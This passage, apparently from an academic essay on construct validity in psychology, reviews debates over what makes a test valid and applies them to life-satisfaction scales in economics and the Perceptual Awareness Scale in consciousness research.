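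But the method has a large effect. When different people judge the two traits, the traits correlate at about 0.2, and when the same person judges both, the correlation is between 0.55 and 0.60. A psychologist who used only questionnaires might conclude that anxious people are usually irritable. The correlation of 0.60 is higher than the correlation of 0.45 between the two measures of anxiety, so questionnaire scores for anxiety predict questionnaire scores for irritability better than they predict a friend's rating of the person's anxiety. Campbell and Fiske wanted measures of the same trait to agree better than measures of different traits that merely use the same method, and these measures fail that test.

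So did most of the real data they collected. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. The ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, so children rated high on one trait tended to be rated high on the others. But the ratings of each trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. These were the best four of the eight traits studied. Results from rats were similar. Measures of hunger and thirst taken in an activity wheel correlated 0.87 with each other, about as highly as each correlated with itself on a second test. But the wheel's measure of hunger correlated only 0.48 with a measure of hunger from a different apparatus.

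A high correlation with a test of something else can also count against a test. In 1936 Robert Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence and found that its parts correlated about as strongly with a test of general mental alertness as they did with one another. The social intelligence test therefore gave no good evidence that social intelligence is a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a range. Reliability is agreement between measurements of a trait by very similar methods, and validity is shown by agreement between very different ones. This is a useful way to judge evidence, but methods are rarely as independent as they look. If a woman has told her friend that she is anxious, the friend's rating partly repeats her self-report. Even perfect agreement would not establish which trait the two methods measure. If people who complain a lot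 describe themselves as anxious and also seem anxious to their friends, both methods may be measuring a tendency to complain.

### Three views of what "valid" means

Psychologists can agree on all this evidence and still disagree about what it is evidence for. This disagreement affects which uses of a test they accept.

The educational psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions people base on test scores. Michael Kane also ties validity to interpretations and uses. For both of them, whether a reading test is valid depends on who takes it and what the scores are used for. Cronbach and Meehl had already said something similar, that people validate only "a principle for making inferences".

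Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler definition in *The concept of validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In their view, we use evidence to judge whether a test is valid, but the evidence isn't part of what validity is. They also deny that correlation with an attribute makes a test a valid measure of it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability.

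In an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh had defined a test as valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute. They found that whether a test meets this definition depends on what "measure" means. On the representational theory, IQ tests measure nothing, because two people can get the same IQ with different patterns of answers. In classical test theory, every test perfectly measures its own true score, so every test is valid for something. They concluded, to their own surprise, that the meaning of validity is partly a matter of choice. The later definition makes that choice by treating measurement as a causal relation.

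On a third, coherentist view, a measure is valid to the extent that it fits with everything else people know about the construct. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, find this logic in psychologists' practice. Researchers start from a plausible idea of the construct, then check that people's answers are related to one another as that idea suggests and that the scores vary with other variables as expected. Alexandrova and Haybron compare this with Chang's account of temperature.

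The three views lead to different conclusions about a case in Larroulet Philippi (2021), *Valid for What?*. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has 17 questions, most of them about effects of depression. Some are about sleep, since depressed people often sleep badly. Researchers might use the scale to compare rates of depression in two regions, or to test a new antidepressant. Suppose the new drug is really a sleeping pill. It lowers patients' average total from 20 to 16 because they sleep better, but they are as depressed as before.

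| View | Comparing the regions | Testing the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Messick and Kane | Valid, if the evidence supports the comparison | Not valid |
| Borsboom and colleagues | Valid | Valid, but a poor choice for this purpose |
| Coherentist | Valid as far as the scores fit other evidence | Valid until someone finds evidence that doesn't fit |

Messick and Kane would say the scale is not valid for this trial, because lower totals do not justify inferring less depression. Borsboom and his colleagues would say it still measures depression, because depression affects the answers, even though other things affect them too. A coherentist would lower her opinion of the scale once she noticed that only the answers about sleep had improved, but she might have no reason to if the researchers published only totals.

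The coherentist verdict therefore depends on what people know, even though the sleeping pill was distorting the totals before anyone noticed. Larroulet Philippi argues that accounts of this kind describe validation, the process of justifying a belief that a test is valid, and not validity itself.

He also rejects Borsboom's definition. If a test is valid whenever some variation in the attribute causes some variation in the scores, far too many tests count as valid. Suppose intelligence slightly increases people's income, and income increases how much they travel for pleasure. A survey of holiday travel would then be a valid measure of intelligence. At the other extreme, we could require all variations in the attribute, and nothing else, to affect the scores. No intelligence test could meet that standard, because tests have a limited number of questions and people's motivation and mood affect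 their answers. A threshold in between would be too strict for some purposes and too lenient for others.

Borsboom and his colleagues can reply that whether a test measures something is separate from how well it does so, and that the travel survey is a valid but terrible test of intelligence. This is consistent, but Larroulet Philippi doubts that calling such a test valid helps anyone. A doctor choosing a scale for a drug trial wants to know whether falling totals will mean less depression. Borsboom's question, whether depression affects the answers at all, still matters to her, because if it didn't, the totals would be useless for any purpose that depends on measuring depression. But knowing that it does is not enough for her to start the trial.

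Some philosophers object to the other half of Borsboom's definition, which requires the attribute to exist. Zhao, in *Measuring the non-existent*, would start with the practical work of validation rather than with the assumption that there is something real for the scores to match. The history of temperature gives this some support, since people improved thermometers for two centuries while disagreeing about what heat was. But they still assumed that something in the bath made the mercury rise, and they tried to find out what it was.

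### Validation with too little theory

Most critics of construct validation accept Cronbach and Meehl's logic, or something close to it, but object to how psychologists apply it. Alexandrova and Haybron think the procedure is defensible in principle but that well-being researchers avoid theory. These researchers check whether a new questionnaire correlates plausibly with things like money, health and friendship. Since nearly everything in this field correlates with nearly everything else, almost any questionnaire will pass. Researchers using one questionnaire might conclude that money matters more to well-being than friends do, while those using another might conclude the reverse. Both questionnaires could count as valid, and no further correlations would show which was right without some theory of what well-being is.

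Their other complaint is about how researchers choose questions. The makers of one popular mood questionnaire began with a long list of English words for moods and used statistics to shorten it. Their final list includes "alert" and "attentive" but not joy, sadness or anxiety. The statistical method could identify words that summarized the longer list efficiently, but not the feelings that matter most to a person's life. Alexandrova and Haybron therefore want researchers to argue explicitly that a measure has normative validity, meaning that it reflects what is important about its construct.

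Psychologists might reply that philosophers don't agree about well-being either, so requiring a theory would only import their disputes. Alexandrova and Haybron admit the disagreement, but they ask only for a brief discussion. They say it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being makes its construct important. Researchers who refuse to discuss what well-being is still make a judgment about it whenever they drop a word from the list.

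The same weakness affects validation outside research on well-being. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* contrasts some common practices with the strong, risky tests that validity theorists recommend. Suppose a psychologist predicts only that anxiety scores will correlate positively with poor sleep. A questionnaire about back pain would probably pass that test too, since pain keeps people awake. A riskier prediction would be that the correlation is at least 0.4, stays above 0.3 among people without pain, and is close to zero among people who sleep badly only because they have a new baby. She needs a theory of how anxiety disturbs sleep to make predictions like these.

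### Tests of constructs that nobody has defined clearly

Cronbach and Meehl saw that people have to accept the same theory before they can agree on what a result shows about a test. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others and another also includes hostility that people keep to themselves, the same result may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't.

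Feest (2020), in *Construct validity in psychological tests*, shows that psychologists often disagree about what tests of implicit bias measure. In an implicit association test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. If they sort the name "Emily" as female more quickly when "female" is paired with "family" than when it is paired with "career", researchers infer that they associate women with family. Psychologists developed these tests partly because people may be unable or unwilling to report their prejudices. Some say the tests detect an attitude that people can't observe in themselves. Others think people can usually feel the attitude, and that it is implicit because it arises automatically. At least one prominent model has no separate class of implicit attitudes, only different ways in which the same attitude can influence behaviour.

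Feest concludes that a test can be valid to a degree, relative to a particular construct. She calls a construct lumpy if it covers two or more distinct phenomena. An implicit association test might be reasonably valid for the lumpy construct "bias that people don't report" but not for "bias that people can't observe in themselves". A test can also measure only part of a construct, as an anxiety questionnaire would if it covered worry but not a racing heart. Feest adds that a poor test is no reason to drop a promising construct, because researchers can use the results to improve the construct and then design a better test from it.

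This is a reasonable account of early research, but researchers who can change both the test and the construct can always make them match. When an implicit test fails to predict how people treat others, they can say that it measures a kind of bias that rarely affects behaviour. The best protection is Cronbach and Meehl's rule about fresh data. A redefined construct should lead to a new prediction that could fail, for example about when this kind of bias does affect behaviour.

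### When no correlation could settle the matter

Feest expects evidence to improve a construct, but Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, point out that some philosophers would not accept this, at least for well-being. Lange and Grünbaum distinguish two kinds of theory. One describes what well-being consists of, for example pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. The other describes how signs of well-being, such as good health and cheerful moods, go together, without saying whether each is part of well-being, a cause of it or only an indicator.

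Construct validation directly tests only the second kind. Someone who thinks data can also help revise a theory of what well-being consists of may take a good set of correlations as evidence that a scale measures it. But many moral philosophers think we learn what is good for people by reflecting on values, not by analysing surveys. Such a philosopher can accept every correlation and still doubt that the scale measures well-being. Lange and Grünbaum conclude that construct validation can answer some sceptics but not others, so people on both sides should say which view of method they start from.

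Their argument applies mainly to constructs that contain a value judgment. Few people think we could learn what anxiety is by reflection alone. If researchers found that the same symptoms had different causes in two groups of patients and responded to different treatments, most psychologists would be willing to divide anxiety into two constructs.

### Laws about people or facts about words

People who agree that they "often feel tense" tend to disagree that they are "usually relaxed". Anyone who speaks English could predict this from the meanings of the words, without studying anxious people. Uher (2021) argues that misconceptions about language lead psychologists to confuse the phenomena they study with the constructs they use to think about them, and both with the words and scores that stand for them. One result is that they mistake networks of meanings for the networks of laws that Cronbach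 and Meehl had in mind.

If she is right, some construct validation is close to circular. Suppose a new questionnaire on worry correlates 0.7 with an old one on anxiety, and half the statements in one paraphrase statements in the other. The correlation then mostly shows that people answer similar sentences in similar ways. It would be high even if people judged their own anxiety very inaccurately.

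Most psychologists would agree that a property, the concept of that property and the word for it are three different things, so confusing them is a careless habit rather than a flaw in the method. Some correlations also don't depend on wording. The meaning of "tense" doesn't imply that people who tick it will have sweaty palms when they fail an exam, or that a stranger who watches them for ten minutes will notice them fidgeting. Uher's criticism is therefore a good reason to give more weight to physiological and behavioural evidence than to agreement between questionnaires.

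Laura Bringmann and Markus Eronen draw similar advice from the history of physics. They recommend that psychologists investigate the causal mechanisms that connect an attribute with its measure, and look for robust results, meaning results that independent methods agree on. Physicists could explain how warmth makes mercury rise in a tube. To explain how anxiety raises a questionnaire score, a psychologist would have to find out what happens when someone reads "I often feel tense". The person may remember the last few days, compare herself with her sister, or repeat what she has always believed about herself. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching how people arrive at their answers, because pupils who keep misreading the questions on a mathematics test may get low scores for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

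*Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* takes the more radical position that psychologists should abandon nomological networks and treat evaluating theories and validating tests as separate tasks. There is a case for this, since a network of laws can link anxiety to poor sleep without explaining the link. But researchers can't separate the two tasks completely. They usually need test scores to evaluate a theory of anxiety, and they need some theory of anxiety to know what the scores should predict.

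### How many common questionnaires pass basic checks

Before comparing a questionnaire with anything else, researchers can check whether the answers to it are related in the way its scoring assumes. Hussey and Hughes (2020), in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, did this for 15 widely used questionnaires, which contain 26 separate scales. They had data from 144,496 experimental sessions, and used four kinds of test:

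- Internal consistency: do people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others?
- Test-retest reliability: do people get similar scores when they take the scale again, immediately or after a delay?
- Factor structure: do the answers cluster in the way the scoring assumes, for example around a single trait?
- Measurement invariance: does the scale work in the same way for men and women, and for people of different ages?

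Researchers most often report only the first of these. By that standard, 23 of the 26 scales (88%) looked good, but only one (4%) did when Hussey and Hughes applied all four. The scales were also more likely to fail the tests that researchers report less often, and in particular failed measurement invariance much more often than internal consistency.

Invariance matters whenever someone compares groups. Suppose an anxiety scale includes the statement "I cry easily", and women are more likely than men to agree with it at the same level of anxiety. Women will then have a higher average score even if they are no more anxious than men. The scale could still work well for comparing one woman with another.

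Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, attacked the study on his blog, Replication Index. In *Hidden invalidity of personality measures* (2019), he objects that Hussey and Hughes ignored convergent and discriminant evidence. In *Measurement invariance*, he adds that they tested the structure of the scales with a model that psychologists already knew to be false, so its poor fit was no surprise. A simple model can fail for harmless reasons. For example, if two questions on a scale have similar wording, the answers to them will agree more closely than a single trait can explain, even though both questions measure that trait.

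Schimmack is right that these tests can't settle whether a scale is valid. All four concern only how answers to a scale relate to one another, to later answers, or to a person's age and gender. A scale could pass them all and still measure something other than what its name suggests. The 4% figure is low partly because it counts only scales that passed all four tests. If each scale had an 80% chance of passing each of four unrelated tests, only about 41% would pass all four. But one scale in 26 is still far below 41%, and the failures of invariance remain a serious problem for anyone who has used these scales to compare men with women or young people with old.

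In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to estimate how well a test measures its construct, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. He adds that successfully repeating a study tells us little if its measures are not valid, because the second study will contain the same mistake.

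## Two hard cases: happiness surveys and reports of awareness

Psychologists who doubt an anxiety questionnaire can check it against physical signs such as sweaty palms. Researchers who study happiness or conscious awareness want to know how a person's life, or the thing in front of her, seems to her, so they have fewer outside checks and mostly have to ask. Economists who use happiness surveys argue mainly about whether the steps on the scale are equal, while researchers who study visual awareness argue about whether one of their main scales measures awareness at all.

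### When unequal steps reverse a comparison

Survey researchers often ask people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and offer whole numbers from 0 to 10. They then compare the averages of different groups. If everyone in group A answers 5, while half of group B answers 2 and the other half 7, A's average is 5 and B's is 4.5, so A seems more satisfied. But if a 7 stands for 10 units of satisfaction, while a 2 and a 5 stand for 2 and 5 units, B's average is 6 and A's is still 5. This rescaling preserves the order of the answers, so we can't tell from the answers alone which averages are right.

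We can see why the order flips by comparing the groups one step at a time:

| People who answered at least | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the same for 4 and 5) | 100% | 50% |
| 6 (the same for 7) | 0% | 50% |

A leads by half a group on each of the three steps from 2 to 5, and B leads by the same amount on each of the two steps from 5 to 7. Multiplying each lead by the size of its step and subtracting B's total from A's gives the difference between the averages. If every step is one point, A's total is 1.5 and B's is 1, so A's average is higher by 0.5. B's average is higher whenever the two upper steps together are larger than the three lower ones.

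No rescaling can reverse the order of two groups' averages if the same group has the larger share of people answering above each step where the shares differ. If half of B had answered 2 and the other half 5, A would have the higher average whatever the sizes of the steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, prove a corresponding condition for regression, which economists use to compare, for example, employed and unemployed people of the same age and income. They split the scale at each step and estimate how much unemployment changes the chance of answering above the split. If all ten estimates have the same sign, no order-preserving rescaling can reverse the overall result.

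### Bond and Lang's challenge

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that some order-preserving rescaling can reverse virtually every finding from surveys of this type. The findings they challenged included the claim that marriage makes people happier, according to *The comparability of subjective scales*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute. Fabian et al. (2024) conclude from this that researchers cannot rely on most of the basic results about life satisfaction.

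Bond and Lang also argued that people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are, so a group that leads on every step of the scale may still be less happy on average. Suppose a survey offers only "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Of the married people, 40% choose "very happy" and the rest "pretty happy". Of the single people, 30% choose "very happy" and 70% "pretty happy". But perhaps single people sit near the top of each category and married people near the bottom. If the single people's true levels are 6.5 for "pretty happy" and 9.5 for "very happy", and the married people's are 4.5 and 7.5, the single people average 7.4 and the married people 5.7.

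This second argument seems to matter little in practice. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people for a whole number and then for their exact position within it, and regressions using either answer gave nearly identical results. An 11-point scale also leaves less room for differences among people who give the same answer than a choice of three phrases does.

The argument about rescaling is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that rescaling could reverse a finding. Some rescalings are absurd, such as one that makes the difference between 9 and 10 larger than the difference between 0 and 9. Few people could have such a scale in mind when they answer. To know whether Bond and Lang's argument threatens a particular finding, researchers need to know how unevenly people space the points on the scale.

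### How unevenly people use the scale

In a revised version with new experiments, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measure unevenness with a number they call C. It is the standard deviation of the sizes of the ten steps between 0 and 10, divided by the largest standard deviation that ten steps could have. C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. If five of the steps were three times as large as the other five, C would be about 0.17. In the example of groups A and B, stretching only the step from 6 to 7, so that 7 stands for 10, gives a C of about 0.23. A gentler rescaling would also reverse the order of the groups, because the steps from 5 to 7 need to be only a little over 50% larger than the steps from 2 to 5. The smallest C that reverses them is about 0.05.

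Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain in April 2026. After answering the life satisfaction question, each person saw a line with a slider for every number. The sliders for 0 and 10 stayed at the ends, and the rest started in random positions. People moved these until the distances matched what they had meant by the numbers. To check that people understood the task, the researchers first had them copy an uneven arrangement, and 883 people passed this and an attention check. The average C among them was 0.17, after corrections for people who moved the sliders too little and for those who said they had meant the steps to be equal. About 36% had meant equal steps, another third had a C below 0.2, and very few were above 0.5.

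People may not know how they use a scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the result with other methods. In one, they told a random half of the people in a survey to treat the steps as equal and measured how much the two halves' answers differed. In another, people rated their own height or weight from 0 to 10 and later stated it in ordinary units, which showed how many centimetres or kilograms each step covered. They also used data from a separate survey in which people stated the size of each step directly.

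| Method | Average C |
|---|---|
| Sliders | 0.17 |
| Instruction to treat steps as equal | 0.12 |
| Stating the size of each gap | 0.12 |
| Ratings of height | 0.14 |
| Ratings of weight | 0.17 to 0.24 |

The methods rest on different assumptions. The researchers could compare only the height and weight ratings with a physical scale, but those ratings are informative about satisfaction only if people rate satisfaction the way they rate height and weight. The sliders concern satisfaction itself but depend on people's insight into their own answers. The similar results from such different methods are good evidence that most people's steps are not wildly uneven.

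Kaiser and Lepinteur call the departure from equal steps mild, which is fair compared with a C of 1, but a person who left all the sliders in their random starting positions would have scored only about 0.3 on average. The methods in the 2025 version also gave conflicting results about which steps are large. The instruction to use equal steps suggested that the steps between 0 and 4 are wider than the later ones, while the height ratings suggested that the wide steps are between 8 and 10. Economists have a rough idea of how wrong the scale might be but can't yet correct it. People seem to differ from one another haphazardly, so some of their errors will cancel when researchers average the answers.

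None of the methods tests whether differences in satisfaction have sizes. If satisfaction is only ordinal, as Michell suspects of psychological attributes in general, the distances people describe by moving the sliders don't exist.

### How many published results could change

To find out what this unevenness does to research, Kaiser and Lepinteur collected studies of life satisfaction and happiness from the top 30 economics journals between 2010 and May 2025. They were able to reproduce 73 papers, with 28,522 estimates. For each estimate they looked for the least uneven scale that would reverse its direction or change whether it was statistically significant at the 5% level. (Significant estimates are those that would rarely arise by chance if there were no real effect.)

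| Change | Possible with a C of 0.15 to 0.20 | Possible with any order-preserving rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate changes direction | 25% | 60% |
| A significant result stops being significant | 15% | 24% |
| A result that was not significant becomes so | 30% | 60% |

A quarter of all estimates is a lot, but about four fifths of them concern background variables that the papers did not report. Among the originally significant estimates on which authors based their conclusions, hardly any changed direction at a realistic C. Of the results with p-values below 0.001, 95% stayed significant under every rescaling, but about 85% of those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost their significance at a C of 0.15 to 0.20.

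Bond and Lang were right that many results depend on the scale, but an economist who finds a strong link between unemployment and low satisfaction can usually trust its direction. She can trust its size much less, which is a problem because governments often want to know it. To decide how much to spend on preventing unemployment, officials may ask how large a rise in income would make up for losing a job. Economists answer by dividing the effect of unemployment by the effect of the logarithm of income. If the ratio is r, the person needs extra income of exp(r) − 1 times what they earned before.

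In data from 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur found a ratio of 1.65 with equal steps, which corresponds to extra income of about $226,000 a year for someone on the median income of $54,000. If C can be as high as 0.20, that figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. The range was much wider across published studies, where the average ratio varied between about 2 and 5 under realistic scales. By the same formula, these ratios correspond to extra income of about 6 times and 147 times the original amount.

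Rescaling is no more of a problem for happiness surveys than for others. Some rescaling could reverse 41% of the estimates for well-being in the five leading economics journals, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust.

### Whether averages need equal steps

Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, argues that researchers have no right to assume without evidence that the steps between answers are equal. He suspects they do so because the answers are numerals, and numerals are evenly spaced. He calls this the representational fallacy and compares it to thinking that 32 °F is twice as hot as 16 °F. People who reason this way would believe the steps were equal even if they were not, so their belief is unjustified even if it is true.

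Wodak applies this to a claim by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that people remember a painful episode by its worst moment and give too little weight to how long it lasted. Kahneman's evidence came from patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, from 0 (no pain) to 10 (intolerable pain). One patient's ratings over 24 minutes add up to about 68, with a peak of 8. Wodak imagines another whose ratings add up to about 27 over a much shorter time, with a peak of 9. If the second patient remembers the procedure as worse, Kahneman would call this a bias. But if each point on the scale stands for ten times as much pain as the one below, the second patient's single minute at 9 outweighs the first patient's whole procedure, and her memory is accurate.

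Some of Kahneman's evidence doesn't depend on the sizes of the steps. In another experiment, people held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C, which still hurt. Most preferred to repeat the longer trial. That trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, so they chose more pain on any scale. Wodak accepts that this may show a bias towards episodes that end well.

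He also proposes that researchers label the points on a scale with letters instead of numbers when they have no evidence that the steps are equal, so that nobody is tempted to average the responses.

Larroulet Philippi (2023), in *Well-Being Measurements and the Linearity Assumption*, agrees that nobody has justified the assumption of equal steps but argues that comparisons of totals and averages do not need it. If the step from 8 to 9 were ten times as large as every other step, the second colonoscopy patient's total would rise only from 27 to 36, still far below 68. To reverse the comparison, that step would have to be about 42 times as large as the others, assuming the others are equal. Comparisons in real surveys can be similarly robust. Denmark has a higher average life satisfaction than Britain unless the first three steps of the scale are at least 86 times as large as the last seven.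 In a classic 1974 study of income and happiness on a three-point scale, the richest group comes out happier than the next richest unless the first step is at least eight times as large as the second.

Larroulet Philippi also doubts Wodak's reasons for expecting steps that grow tenfold. Wodak points to experiments in which people's ratings of loudness rise with the logarithm of the sound's physical intensity. But the experience of loudness may rise with the logarithm of intensity too, as Fechner thought. If so, people could be reporting their experience on an even scale. Some of the research suggests that people use logarithmic steps when they have about 50 answers to choose from and equal steps when they have fewer than ten.

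Larroulet Philippi has the stronger argument. Researchers can calculate how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn a comparison, and the answer differs from one comparison to the next. Using letters instead of numbers would hide that the Danish result is much safer than the comparison between groups A and B. Wodak is still right to ask for evidence. The slider experiment provides some for life satisfaction but little for pain, where a scratch might rate a 1 and the top of the scale is agony.

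### Comparing one person's 7 with another's

Even if everyone used equal steps, one person's 7 might stand for more happiness than another's. *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out four conditions that must all hold before researchers can take the numbers at face value:

1. The feeling has intensities, and the differences between them have sizes.
2. Each person's answers rise evenly with the feeling.
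3. Each person uses the numbers in the same way over time.
4. Different people use the numbers in the same way.

If the first condition fails, no scale can measure amounts of happiness. The other conditions can fail by degrees. Random differences in how people use the scale don't matter much, because they cancel out in large groups. But if French people on average reserve 10 for a greater happiness than Germans do, a comparison of the two countries will be biased however many people answer. Researchers who know the size of the difference can correct for it. The third condition may not hold for McClimans's patients, whose idea of a good life changed as they lost their mobility.

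The working paper gives a reason to expect the last three conditions to hold roughly. People who answer a survey want the researcher to understand them, so they try to use the scale as they think others will. The economist Thomas Schelling studied similar problems. He asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Station. On a happiness scale, the obvious choice is to space the numbers evenly and let 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best that people actually feel. There are endless ways to space the numbers unevenly, and nobody could guess which one a stranger would pick.

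This theory is plausible, and it fits well with the third of people who told Kaiser and Lepinteur that they meant equal steps. The claim about the ends of the scale is weaker, because a person can only guess how happy the happiest people are, and someone who has had a hard life may guess lower than someone who has not.

The paper's evidence for the first condition comes from introspection. Most people would agree that falling into a bath of acid is at least twice as bad as stubbing a toe. If they are right, pain has more structure than military rank. But they may only mean that the acid is much worse, which is a judgment about the order of differences and doesn't show that the differences can be added together.

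### A scale that volunteers designed

Neuroscientists who study consciousness look for the brain activity that accompanies awareness of something. Typically they show volunteers a shape so briefly that they sometimes see it and sometimes miss it, then compare brain activity in the two cases. This requires sorting the cases correctly, but one volunteer may call a faint flicker "seen" while another who has the same experience calls it "unseen".

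In 2004 Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard tried to avoid this problem by letting volunteers design the scale. They showed them triangles, circles and squares for between 16 and 192 thousandths of a second and asked how clear the experience was. They suggested "no experience at all" and "a clear image" as the ends, but people were free to ignore this. Almost everyone settled on four steps, which became the Perceptual Awareness Scale. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* reproduces the official descriptions, which amount to this:

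| Step | Description |
|---|---|
| No experience | No impression of the shape, and any answer about it is a guess |
| Brief glimpse | A feeling that something appeared, but no idea what |
| Almost clear experience | An ambiguous impression, some parts more vivid than others, and near certainty about the answer |
| Clear experience | An unambiguous impression and no doubt about the answer |

In *Seeing without Seeing?*, the scale's developers report that people identified a shape faster and more accurately the more clearly they said they saw it. They also used the scale with GR, a patient with blindsight. People with this condition say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. The developers describe GR as having degraded conscious vision, so patients who seem to perceive without awareness may have weak experiences that a yes-or-no question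 misses.

The descriptions mix how the shape looked with how sure the person is of her answer. The ratings are also poorly standardized. Ramsøy and Overgaard collected separate ratings for colour, shape and position, but *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* criticizes researchers for now often asking for a single rating and changing the wording from one experiment to the next.

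### Seeing clearly and being aware

*The Mismeasure of Consciousness* (Michel, 2019) raises an objection that better wording would not answer. Michel distinguishes two steps in using the scale. The volunteer looks inward and gives a rating, which is an indication. The researcher then infers from the rating how conscious the volunteer was of the shape, and that conclusion is a measurement outcome. Most critics attack the first step by doubting that people can report their experiences accurately. Michel asks what justifies the second step, even if every report is accurate.

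Michel answers that clarity may belong to what a person perceives and not to her awareness of it. Someone who looks at a tree in fog sees a blurred, pale tree, but she can be fully aware of how blurred and pale it looks. Michel uses the philosopher U. T. Place's term, the phenomenological fallacy, for the mistake of treating properties of what we experience as properties of the experience itself. The experience of seeing a green tree, for example, is not itself green. Michel thinks the visual system may likewise represent a shape as faint or sharp whether or not the person is conscious of it.

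He argues that a person who gives a rating of "brief glimpse" may have been only slightly conscious of the shape, or may have been conscious of a faint and imprecise shape. Researchers can't tell which is right from the ratings alone. He doesn't deny that awareness comes in degrees, or that these degrees could affect the ratings.

Supporters of the scale could reply that it agrees with an independent measure. People mostly choose the lowest step when they can tell shapes apart no better than chance, and higher steps when they do better. *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge* (2023) reports a similar agreement in its title. Agreement between different methods persuaded physicists to trust thermometers.

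But Michel can explain the agreement without mentioning levels of consciousness. If a shape stays on the screen longer, the visual system forms a sharper and stronger picture of it. This makes the shape easier to identify and also makes it look clearer, so accuracy and ratings rise together. Two thermoscopes open to the air would agree for a similar reason when a storm came, though neither would be showing a change in warmth. The agreement would support the scale only if there were reason to think that people perform better because they are more conscious of the shape. Confidence ratings, and bets that people place on their own answers, agree less well with the scale.

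This affects which electrical brain signal neuroscientists take as the sign of visual awareness. There are two main candidates, one at the back of the brain about 200 milliseconds after the shape appears and one at the front after about 300. Most studies that use the Perceptual Awareness Scale support the earlier one. In one experiment, Andersen and colleagues could predict people's ratings from early activity at the back of the brain but not from later activity at the front. If Michel is right, the early signal may mark when the visual system makes the shape clear or unclear, and the person may become conscious of the shape only at the later signal.

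### Replies in defence of the scale

Skóra, Del Pin and colleagues (2021), in *No validity without a theory*, answer that nobody can judge whether a scale is valid without a theory of what it should measure. The Perceptual Awareness Scale is based on the theory that people can be aware of something to different degrees, which consist in how intense, precise and stable their representation of it is. On that theory, a scale of clarity measures what it should. Skóra and colleagues think that Michel assumed a different theory without saying so, then criticized the scale for not fitting it. They also object to his phrase "levels of consciousness", which most researchers use for the difference between being awake and being in a coma.

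Skóra and colleagues are right that the dispute is about theory, but this does less to defend the scale than they suggest. If degrees of awareness are by definition degrees of clarity, the scale is safe from Michel's objection for the same reason that Bridgman's measuring rods could not be wrong about length. But neuroscientists who use the scale to find the basis of consciousness want to convince people who hold other theories, and those people can accept every rating and still question whether it shows awareness. Skóra and colleagues concede that researchers, themselves included, have generally chosen the scale because it looks suitable, without stating the theory behind it.

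Even the claim that awareness comes in degrees is hard to test independently of a scale. According to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (2024), some studies found that awareness switches on all at once, while others, including Ramsøy and Overgaard's, found that it emerges gradually. Some of the first group used a 21-point scale labeled only at the ends. Researchers need a scale they trust to decide whether awareness is gradual, but their choice of scale may depend on what they already believe about this.

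Overgaard and his colleague Kristian Sandberg have defended the scale on more practical grounds. In a passage that Michel quotes, they admit that a scientist can't check whether reports match a person's inner states one to one. But the person can say which differences she can notice, which is why they let volunteers create the categories. This makes it more likely that the four steps mark differences people really experience, but it doesn't show whether those differences are in awareness or in how the shape looks.

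Sandberg and Overgaard have also replied to a criticism of the first of Michel's two steps. Fahrenfort and colleagues found in 2025 that they could change how clear people said a shape was by punishing some answers with a sound or a loss of money. They concluded that subjective measures don't reliably measure what researchers intend. In *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’* (2025), Sandberg and Overgaard respond that earlier experiments had already shown this, and that researchers have known the limits of such measures for decades and still use them.

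In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* (2025), Fahrenfort and colleagues agree that people knew about the weakness but say nobody had worked out its effects on brain research. If volunteers become reluctant to report faint experiences, researchers will file some conscious cases under "unseen", which distorts their estimates of both conscious and unconscious processing. This is a serious practical problem, and experimenters can reduce it by keeping instructions and rewards constant. That would not answer Michel's objection, which applies even to people who report their experiences perfectly.

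### Evidence that would help

Happiness researchers need evidence about how people turn feelings into numbers. In cognitive interviews, which Fabian et al. use, people explain how they chose their answers, so an interviewer can learn whether someone's 10 means "perfect" or "as good as anyone could expect". Response times give less direct evidence. People tend to answer faster when their happiness is far from the border between two answers, so a quick "very happy" may come from someone well inside that category.

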